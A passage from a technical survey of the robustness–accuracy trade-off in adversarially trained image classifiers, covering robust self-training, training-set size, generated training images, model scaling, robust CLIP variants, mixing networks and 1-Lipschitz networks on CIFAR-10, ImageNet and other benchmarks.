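| Robust self-training | $(0.8, 0.2)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |

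The first two rows show a trade-off, although the true weights have no error on either measure. Robust self-training does better than the methods in those rows without using more labels.

The guarantee has a geometric explanation. If we treat the average squared disagreement as a squared distance, robust self-training finds the weights closest to the standard ones among those that meet the robustness requirements. The true weights also meet these requirements, so moving to the closest weights can't increase the distance to the true ones. In the example, the move removes 0.8 of the standard predictor's error of 1 and leaves 0.2.

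The proof assumes that the learner knows the full distribution of inputs, as if it had unlimited unlabelled data, and that the allowed perturbations never change the output. It also requires exact robustness across the whole distribution. None of these conditions holds exactly for a network trained on photographs.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method with 500,000 unlabelled photographs from Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was made. They used a wide residual network and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with PGD.

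| Training | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

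Robust self-training raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points for adversarial training and 5.7 points for TRADES, and it also improved robust accuracy. The labels from the standard model seem to matter, because the unlabelled images alone do not explain these gains. Robust consistency training used the same images but only required predictions to stay the same under perturbation, and its standard accuracy was 83.2%.

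The trade-off shrank but did not disappear. For a fair comparison, the standard network must also be trained on the extra images, which raises its accuracy to 96.4%. The clean-accuracy gap is then 4.6 points for the version with adversarial training and 6.7 points for the one with TRADES.

At smaller radii, Raghunathan and colleagues found higher standard accuracy with robust self-training than with ordinary training. These results come from a smaller network:

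| Radius | Standard training | Adversarial training, standard / robust | Robust self-training, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63% | 94.15% / 85.59% | 95.58% / 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 94.63% | 92.69% / 77.87% | 95.15% / 83.50% |

The standard networks in this table did not use the unlabelled images. On the larger architecture, those images raised standard accuracy by 1.2 points. A similar increase here would put the standard network slightly above both robust ones, so the results don't show that robustness itself improved standard accuracy.

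Training against some perturbations does not reduce standard accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%. These perturbations are much more visible than ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, so a perturbation's visibility does not determine how much accuracy is lost.

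### Two experiments on training-set size

If limited data cause the loss of standard accuracy, that loss should shrink as the training set grows. The results of two experiments seem to conflict on this.

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy, especially on MNIST. With more examples, the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the standard ones. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that perturbed examples help at first by adding variety to a small dataset, much as shifted or mirrored images do, and that the inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy becomes visible once there is enough data.

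Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, where the gap shrank as they increased the training set from 1,250 images to all 50,000. They conclude that the trade-off could disappear with unlimited data.

| | Tsipras and colleagues | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Attacks | ℓ2 and ℓ∞, several radii | ℓ∞, radii 1/255 and 2/255 |
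| Smallest training sets | around 100 examples, according to Dong and colleagues | 1,250 examples |
| Trend in the clean-accuracy gap | from a benefit to a loss | from a larger loss to a smaller one |

The results are compatible if the gap first grows and then shrinks as the training set grows. Dong and colleagues note that the earlier benefit appeared only on MNIST or with extremely small training sets. Even the smallest sets in the later experiment may have been larger than the size at which the gap peaks.

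The two groups also found similar gaps when training on the full CIFAR-10 training set. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the network that Tsipras and colleagues trained on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images had a gap of 2.1 points. Raghunathan and colleagues also gave the two kinds of images equal weight and found a gap of 1.9 points. The groups disagree mainly about what would happen with more data.

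A shrinking gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because robust and standard networks both make fewer mistakes as data increase. Even if a robust network always made a third more mistakes than a standard one, the gap in percentage points would shrink. On the full dataset at radius 2/255, the robust network in the second experiment still made 36% more mistakes (error rates of 7.31% and 5.37%). The experiments also used radii of at most a quarter of the usual 8/255, and robustness and accuracy may conflict only at larger radii.

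### When more data make a robust model worse

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved that the effect of more data depends on the strength of the attack. They distinguish three regimes:

- With a weak attacker, the robust model's test loss falls steadily as data increase.
- With a medium attacker, the loss can fall, then rise, then fall again.
- With a strong attacker, more data increase the loss, except perhaps for a short initial stage.

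A small example shows how more data can hurt. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, each with variance 1 and a mean of 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other. A simple form of adversarial training for linear classifiers multiplies each training example by its label, then averages each feature across the examples. If the absolute value of a feature's average is larger than the attack radius, the classifier gives that feature a weight of 1 or −1, matching the average's sign. Otherwise, it ignores the feature.

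| Attack radius | Standard accuracy, 10 examples | Standard accuracy, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 83% | about 50% |

At radius 0.1, the classifier estimates the sign of each feature more accurately with more data. At radius 0.3, every feature is too weak to be useful under attack. With 10 examples, random variation makes many averages larger than 0.3, so the classifier keeps those features by mistake, usually with the right sign. With 1,000 examples, it correctly discards nearly all of them and has to guess.

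This could produce the pattern Tsipras and colleagues observed. Raghunathan and colleagues say the weak-attacker model can also produce the pattern in the other experiment, because the difference in standard error between robust and standard models first rises and then falls to zero as training data increases. In the strong-attacker model, the perturbations are large enough to change the true answer, and the trade-off remains even with unlimited data.

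For photographs, the separation between classes and the judgement of human viewers suggest that the usual perturbation radii fall in the weak-attacker regime. The experiments on training-set size cannot settle this, because even the largest sets contained only a limited number of images.

### Which examples matter

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of training set size at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, and also used CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. When they removed training images at random, the clean-accuracy gap stayed the same or grew. This fits the trend Raghunathan and colleagues found at smaller radii.

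By contrast, the gap shrank as Dong and colleagues removed more of the lowest-quality images, the ambiguous ones that networks rarely classified correctly under attack. With only the best 10% of the images, standard and adversarial training gave similar standard accuracy on all three datasets, and adversarial training with PGD was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The size of the training set therefore doesn't determine the gap by itself, since the gap closed on the best 10% of CIFAR-10, which is only 5,000 images. But it closed partly because removing difficult images makes the standard network less accurate. When Dong and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two equal halves by quality, standard training on the low-quality half gave higher standard accuracy than standard training on the high-quality half.

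Difficult images also affect *robust overfitting*, in which a network's robust accuracy on test images begins to fall partway through training. Stopping training early avoids this. Dong and colleagues found that the decline disappeared on CIFAR-10 when they removed the lowest-quality training images, about 30% of the set for adversarial training and 50% for TRADES. Removing the same number at random did not prevent it. Adversarial training thus seems to handle ambiguous examples badly, even though they are useful for standard training.

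More data may not solve the problem, because extra images help only if they contain information that the robust network can learn. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding unrelated images reduced robustness, and they recommend choosing extra data carefully.

### Accuracy on training and test images

Yang and colleagues compared the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) of several methods on CIFAR-10. They measured the gap separately for unchanged images and for images attacked using PGD with ten steps at radius 0.031.

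| Method | Standard accuracy, training | Standard accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 99.76% | 84.96% | 88.26% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

(The weight $\beta$ is the same as $1/\lambda$ in the TRADES objective.)

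The adversarially trained network has a generalisation gap of 16.33 points on unchanged images and 49.94 points on attacked images, while the standard network has a gap of 6.19 points on unchanged images. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 0.16 points on the training images but by 10.30 points on the test images, so almost all of the loss in test accuracy comes from poorer generalisation.

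The generalisation gap was smaller on Restricted ImageNet, with an attack radius of 0.005. The adversarially trained network had a standard accuracy of 96.22% on the training images and 90.33% on the test images. Its robust accuracy was 8.23 points lower on the test images than on the training images. The standard network had 93.47% accuracy on the test images, so adversarial training lowered standard test accuracy by about 3 points.

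These measurements don't show that a better training method could close the gap, because even an inherent trade-off can appear only on new inputs. On the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, for example, a classifier can fit a large training sample robustly, but no classifier is both very accurate and robust on new points. Yang and colleagues therefore need their separate argument about the distance between classes to conclude that training is responsible.

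Their comparison of methods is more direct evidence that training matters. Gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the loss around each image, gave 80.74% standard and 21.32% robust accuracy. Locally linear regularisation, which penalises curvature in the loss around each image, gave 91.44% standard and 22.05% robust accuracy. The two methods were about equally robust under this attack, but gradient regularisation lost 13 points of standard accuracy and locally linear regularisation only 2. Most of the drop in standard accuracy with gradient regularisation was therefore avoidable at that level of robustness.

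Smoothness alone did not make the networks generalise well. TRADES with $\beta = 6$ had an average local steepness of 13, compared with 26 for adversarial training and 426 for standard training, yet its standard accuracy on test images was only about 1 point higher than that of adversarial training. In linear classifiers, limiting the steepness widens the margin between classes and usually helps generalisation, but Yang and colleagues did not find this benefit in their robust networks.

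### What dropout changes

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to make it harder for a network to rely on particular combinations of them. The dropout rate was 20% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on SVHN. The table shows test accuracy, with standard accuracy first and robust accuracy second. Their version of robust self-training used only labelled images.

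| Dataset and method | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.51% / 43.51% | 85.20% / 43.07% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 83.87% / 41.75% | 85.49% / 40.24% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with $\beta = 3$ | 85.55% / 46.63% | 86.43% / 49.01% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ | 84.46% / 48.58% | 84.69% / 52.32% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.68% / 54.17% | 93.05% / 57.90% |
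| SVHN, robust self-training | 92.39% / 51.39% | 95.19% / 55.22% |
| SVHN, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ | 91.83% / 58.12% | 93.46% / 63.24% |

On SVHN, all three methods improved on both measures. With dropout, the most accurate robust network was 1.5 points less accurate than the standard network (96.66%), compared with 3.5 points without dropout. This is good evidence that the original training procedure caused part of the accuracy loss on that dataset.

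The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. Dropout improved both standard and robust accuracy for TRADES, but for adversarial training and robust self-training it raised standard accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy. The clean-accuracy gap for TRADES with $\beta = 6$ fell only from 9.35 to 9.18 points. Dropout made that network more robust but recovered little of the standard accuracy it had lost.

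The generalisation gap can narrow by much more than accuracy on new images improves. For TRADES with $\beta = 6$ on CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy fell by 16 points, from 42.65 to 26.49. About 12 of those points came from lower robust accuracy on the training images, and fewer than 4 from higher robust accuracy on the test images.

Changing the training method in other ways may recover more accuracy. Lamb and colleagues' interpolated adversarial training, which also trains on blends of images, reached 93.6% standard and 45.1% robust accuracy in a comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues. Its standard accuracy was about 6 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training, with almost the same robust accuracy and no unlabelled images. However, the robust accuracy was not measured with AutoAttack, so it may be too high.

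The CIFAR-10 results suggest that a shortage of useful data is more to blame than a lack of dropout. Dropout raised the standard accuracy of adversarial training by 1.7 points and that of TRADES with $\beta = 6$ by 0.2. Robust self-training with 500,000 extra images raised the standard accuracy of the two methods by 4.5 and 5.7 points, although the dropout and self-training experiments used different networks and training settings. Since the extra images did not need human labels, much of what the robust networks lacked was information about the distribution of images.

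## How much accuracy robust models lose as models and data grow

Robust networks now lose much less accuracy on CIFAR-10 than they did in 2017–2020. A robust network from 2025 labels 95.76% of unchanged test images correctly, slightly more than the ordinary network Zhang and colleagues used for comparison in 2019 (95.29%). But it is still 3.74 percentage points behind the best ordinary networks, which reach 99.50%. Much of the progress came from training on computer-generated images, and larger networks and longer training also helped.

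### The gap on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, the newest entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 were from 2024. The top entry was a wide residual network (WRN) by Bartoldson and colleagues. The list also included a 2023 network by Wang, Pang and colleagues, and MixedNUTS, in which Bai and colleagues combine a standard network with a robust one.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer. RobustBench did not list this network, so its AutoAttack score is the researchers' own measurement. The figure for the best standard network comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which took it from a public leaderboard.

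| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Generated training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to 99.50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard network | not given | not given | 99.50% | not given | 0 |
| Standard WRN-28-10 | 36 million | none | 94.78% | 0.0% | 4.72 |
| Mądry and colleagues (historical) | 46 million | none | 87.14% | 44.04% | 12.36 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 (historical) | 267 million | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 6.25 |
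| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 (historical) | 366 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 5.82 |
| MixedNUTS, 2024 (historical) | two networks | 50 million | 95.19% | 69.71% | 4.31 |
| ViT-L/2, 2025 | about 300 million | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% | 3.74 |

(The parameter counts follow from the architectures. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack where RobustBench lists one.)

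The remaining gap looks larger when measured in error rates. ViT-L/2 mislabels 4.24% of unchanged images, more than eight times as many as the best standard network.

The gap also depends on which standard network is used for comparison. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a smaller robust network, a WRN-28-10, with 92.44% standard accuracy. This is 7.1 points below the best standard network, but only 3.6 points below Bunzel's figure for an ordinary WRN-28-10 and 2.3 points below RobustBench's. Comparing networks of the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training, but the robust network also had 20 million generated images that the ordinary ones lacked, and such images might have improved them too.

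Some apparent gains in robustness disappear under better attacks. MeanSparse, a step applied after training, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But RobustBench also lists 73.10% under an attack that uses approximate gradients to get past the added step, slightly below the original network's score.

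### Other datasets and attacks

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with standard ones across four benchmarks. The table gives the average loss of standard accuracy in percentage points. "Similar architecture" means the same architecture or, where he found no figure for it, a related one.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Gap to best standard model | Gap to similar architecture | Gap to best standard model, ten most robust models |
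|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 5.70 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 13.06 |

CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, which may be one reason robust models lose more accuracy on it. ViT-L/2 also reduced the loss on CIFAR-100, reaching 82.45% standard and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the best network on RobustBench.

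The ImageNet figures below come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). They are also historical, since the newest ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison were from 2024.

| ImageNet network, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
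| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The best standard ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison has 91.0% accuracy, 11.3 points more than Swin-L. The results for these four networks come from 1,000 test images, so each figure could be off by about 3 points. The larger networks did better on both measures, but the training recipes also differed. ResNet-101, for example, had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation.

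One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network of the same architecture. This is weak evidence that robust training improved accuracy, because Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary networks trained with the original recipes, even where newer ones existed.

### What a smaller gap shows

The ViT-L/2 result means that a model does not have to lose more than 3.74 points of standard accuracy to be as robust as ViT-L/2 on CIFAR-10. It does not directly limit how much accuracy a more robust model would have to lose.

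A classifier's standard accuracy is never below its robust accuracy, so if the most robust classifier possible had 95% robust accuracy, it would lose at most 4.5 points of standard accuracy. The most robust classifier could lose 10 points only if its robust accuracy were 89.5% or lower.

The shrinking gap is therefore evidence against a large inherent loss of accuracy at the tested radius, at least for the levels of robustness that networks have reached. But the gap could level off above zero instead of closing. It also provides little evidence about larger radii, where perturbations can start to change what an image shows.

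### Generated training images

Researchers generate the additional images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. They then adversarially train the classifier on a mixture of real and generated images. RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of these images most directly, by training a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and 50 million generated images. The table shows five of the mixtures, with robust accuracy measured with 40-step PGD.

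| Share of generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Training on generated images raised ViT-B/2's clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points each, without a larger network or more epochs. This is strong evidence that the model previously had too little training data. The gain is probably smaller for convolutional networks, because transformers overfit more easily on small datasets.

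The quality of the images also seems to matter. RobustBench lists several versions of WRN-70-16, the architecture that Wang, Pang and colleagues used for their larger network:

| Added training images (all historical) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Additional real data, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated, 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
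| 100 million generated, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

In 2021, a network trained with 100 million generated images had only 0.2 points more standard accuracy than one trained with 1 million. In 2023, training with 50 million images from a better diffusion model came with an increase of 4.5 points. Other training details also changed between these papers, so the better generator may not explain all of the larger increase.

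With plenty of data, putting more weight on robustness can stop improving robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with TRADES on 50 million generated images, raising the TRADES weight from 3 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%. That loss of standard accuracy was avoidable, since the lower weight also gave higher robust accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiment, by contrast, higher weights kept improving robust accuracy.

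### Model size and computation

Wu and colleagues also compared enlarging the network with training it for longer. ViT-L/2 has about 3.5 times as many parameters as ViT-B/2, and each training step takes about 3.3 times as long. The computation column is calculated from their reported training speeds.

| Network | Epochs | Relative computation | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
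| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Training the smaller network longer worked slightly better than enlarging it for about the same computation, although the differences may be partly due to chance. Doing both used 16 times as much computation and removed a quarter of the errors on unchanged images. These gains are small compared with the effect of generated images.

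On RobustBench, larger models have improved mostly in robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained three networks with 100 million generated images each. Robust accuracy rose from 58.50% for the smallest network, with 11 million parameters, to 66.10% for the largest, with 267 million, while standard accuracy rose only from 87.35% to 88.74%.

More data can also make up for a smaller network. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks, with only 79 million parameters but trained on 300 million generated images, reached 93.11% standard and 71.59% robust accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues' network had similar results with more than three times as many parameters and a sixth as many generated images. RobustBench doesn't list how much computation each network used, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

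A poor choice of optimiser can cancel all these advantages. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for wide residual networks, its standard accuracy was 75.06%, compared with 94.35% when they used Lion instead. The same change made almost no difference to a WRN-28-10.

### How far more data could help

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) studied how data affects certified robust accuracy, which counts only provably robust answers, under ℓ2 attacks of radius 36/255 (about 0.14). The networks are 1-Lipschitz, so the output never changes by more than the input does in ℓ2 distance. An image is therefore certified if the correct class's score exceeds the others by a large enough margin.

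They trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points. On a fixed dataset, more computation helped much less, and its benefit gradually levelled off.

Robust accuracy can't keep rising by 5 points with every doubling of the data. A network trained on all 50,000 images had 62% certified robust accuracy. Adding a million images is about 4.4 doublings, so at that rate accuracy would reach about 84%. The best result that Prach and Lampert cite for a million additional generated images is 78.1%, from other researchers who also filtered the images with a model trained on 940 million images. The shortfall could be because the benefit of more data was already levelling off, or because generated images help less than real ones.

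Prach and Lampert also prove that robust learning can require enormous amounts of data. Their task closely resembles Nakkiran's second construction, in which a small feature reveals the label but a robust classifier has to learn the correct label for every string.

With 50,000 training examples, 23 features are enough to make the problem impossible. The first 22 features form about 4.2 million possible strings, and a robust classifier can only guess on those missing from the training set, which contains at most 1.2% of them. Any learning algorithm therefore has less than 51% robust accuracy, averaged over all such tasks. A shortage of data fits a shrinking gap better than an inherent trade-off does, because enough data would remove the problem, although the number of examples required doubles with each added feature.

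How much more data would help robust models on CIFAR-10 depends on how much structure photographs have. Prach and Lampert estimate that the images vary in only about 28 independent ways. Even so, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least $10^{31}$ images to have a training example within a distance of about 1 of a typical test image. Neural networks generalise much better than nearest-neighbour classifiers, so this minimum does not apply to them.

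Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, curves that use training resources to predict robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. According to Prach and Lampert, these curves imply that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take far more computation than training recent large language models. This extrapolation is uncertain because it assumes techniques stay the same. ViT-L/2, which has a different architecture and used a sixth as many generated images, has since exceeded the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

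### Robust networks and human judgement

People seem to recognise most photographs both accurately and robustly, but current robust networks have not learned to classify images just as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 images that two robust ImageNet networks labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty participants then chose between the two labels.

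Each of the four networks used to make the images agreed with participants about half the time. Their average had to be 50%, because on every image one network agrees with the participant and the other doesn't. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

The images were unusual, so the networks' mistakes on them are weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary photographs. But the result suggests that a network can resist small perturbations and still draw different boundaries between classes than people do. Robust networks may therefore not have reached the best possible combination of accuracy and robustness.

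### Large pretrained models

CLIP is a model that learns to match images with their captions. It can classify images for a new task from the class names alone, without training on that task. Making it robust afterwards can be costly. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports the following results for EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, under ten-step PGD with a radius of only 1/255:

| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
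|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 42.55% | 0.03% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned with TeCoA | 16.36% | 11.95% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned with PMG | 18.14% | 12.51% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned with FARE | 21.10% | 10.71% |
| Original CLIP with counterattacks | 53.51% | 20.19% |

Fine-tuning cut standard accuracy by at least half, even though the radius was an eighth of the one usually used for CIFAR-10. But the fine-tuning used Tiny ImageNet, which consists of everyday photographs. Some of the loss may therefore have occurred because training on these photographs made CLIP worse at classifying other kinds of images, and that part would not be inherent to robustness.

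The last method leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and modifies each input at test time to undo a possible attack. It did better on both measures, but ten-step PGD is a weak test of such a defence. A convincing evaluation would use a stronger attack that takes these modifications into account.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead trained a version of CLIP on adversarial images throughout pretraining. It reports that the model became much more robust and kept its ability to classify images for new tasks. If this result holds up, much of the accuracy loss from fine-tuning is avoidable.

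A third option is to change only a small part of a pretrained network. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) found that 5% of the parameters of a vision transformer accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Setting these parameters to zero reduced robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70% and standard accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they matter for both. Setting a random 5% to zero reduced robust accuracy only to 39.48%.

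Their method therefore updates at most about 5% of the parameters. On their largest standard vision transformer, it was more robust to four attacks, including AutoAttack, than updating all parameters. It was also 3 points more accurate on unchanged images than LoRA, a common method that trains small added modules instead.

### Training that treats difficult images differently

Adversarial training usually requires the same robustness radius around every training image. Several methods relax this requirement for images that are hard to classify or lie close to the decision boundary.

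Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argue that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from some images than necessary. Their method adds "helper" examples to training to reduce this excess margin. On RobustBench, their small residual network trained with a million generated images has 86.86% standard accuracy and 57.09% robust accuracy. Another group's network with the same architecture and number of generated images has 83.53% and 56.66%. On the larger WRN-28-10, the gains were only 0.8 points in standard accuracy and 0.2 points in robust accuracy. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses to measure robust accuracy, suits this method because the trained network has no special defence at test time.

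Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* why hard images cause particular problems. Suppose a simple classifier gives a hard example a score of 0.5 and an easy one a score of 4, and an attack lowers both by 0.5. The hard example's error signal (one minus the predicted probability of the correct class) rises from 0.38 to 0.50, but the easy example's rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. Training therefore concentrates even more on hard examples.

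In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy on test images began to fall when the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest training images. They conclude that the network was memorising these images instead of learning something useful from them. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding on low-quality images. As a remedy, Lee and colleagues make the target labels less certain for harder images, so the network can learn from them without fitting their labels exactly.

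In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) separately varied the strength of training perturbations for images close to the decision boundary, defined as correctly classified images whose classification could be changed by an attack of a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening the perturbations for these images hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable strength improved standard accuracy. Full-strength perturbations were essential for the other images.

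Their method uses weaker perturbations for these images and adds a second training objective. The method creates two altered versions of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The second objective trains the network to make its prediction for this blend match the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. This lets the network's internal response change gradually under perturbation, as long as the final label stays the same. They report a better trade-off than four common baselines and 14 other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

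*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) instead gives each class a dummy class for perturbed images that are hard to classify. At test time, predicting the dummy class counts as predicting the original one. The network can then treat clean cat images differently from these perturbed ones and still label both as cats. But this makes robust accuracy harder to measure. An attack that lowers only the "cat" score might push the image into the dummy cat class, which still counts as correct, so a suitable attack has to lower both scores.

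### Mixing a standard and a robust network

Bai and colleagues combine the predictions of two networks. In the simplest version, the combined probabilities are a weighted average, with weight $\alpha$ on the robust network. Suppose an attack makes the standard network completely certain of a wrong class. The combination still gives the correct answer if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than

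$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the required lead is 0.25. On unchanged images, the standard network is usually right and very confident, so it can correct mistakes that the robust network makes with less confidence.

MixedNUTS transforms the outputs with a nonlinear function before mixing them and needs no additional training. It has 95.19% standard and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its robust component is a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images. Wang, Pang and colleagues' network of that kind has 93.25% standard and 70.69% robust accuracy on its own, so mixing raised standard accuracy by about 2 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 1. An earlier version, which uses a third network to help mix the outputs, has 95.23% standard and 68.06% robust accuracy.

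The attack has to target the whole combination, since fooling one component may not change the final answer. Bai and colleagues therefore used an adapted version of AutoAttack, and RobustBench lists the result from that version instead of the slightly higher 70.08% from the ordinary one. ViT-L/2 has since done better on both measures with a single network.

### One architecture, two results

Prach and Lampert give the clearest recent example of a trade-off that persists within a single architecture. They trained the same 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 several times and changed only a number $t$ in the loss function. If $s$ is the list of class scores and $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

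$$\text{cross-entropy}\Big(\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{s}{\text{std}(s)+t} - y\Big),\; y\Big)$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes their overall size irrelevant when $t = 0$, so scores that differ by only 0.01 work as well as scores that differ by 1. When $t$ is above zero, small differences remain small, so the network has to produce larger ones. In a 1-Lipschitz network, larger differences make an image harder to attack. At the tested radius, an image counts as certified only if the correct score leads by more than 0.2.

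| Setting | Standard accuracy | Certified robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| $t = 0.1$ | 76.8% | 61.7% |

No value of $t$ gave good results on both measures. The architecture can evidently reach high standard accuracy, so the 1-Lipschitz constraint alone doesn't explain the low accuracy in the second row. Prach and Lampert also found that such networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly and robustly, but struggle to be both accurate and robust on new images.

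This does not show that every classifier faces the same conflict. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound, so the first network may resist some attacks even though its certified accuracy is 0.0%. For ℓ2 attacks with the much larger radius of 0.5, Wu and colleagues report a transformer with 97.00% standard accuracy and 86.06% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That network was trained with 50 million generated images and has no certificate. Unless AutoAttack greatly overestimates its robustness, it avoids most of the conflict seen in the 1-Lipschitz network.

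Prach and Lampert also looked for features that only a non-robust network can use. They split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are independent patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. They then trained networks on some of these components.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
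| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy with them alone. This supports Tsipras and colleagues' idea that images contain useful non-robust features.

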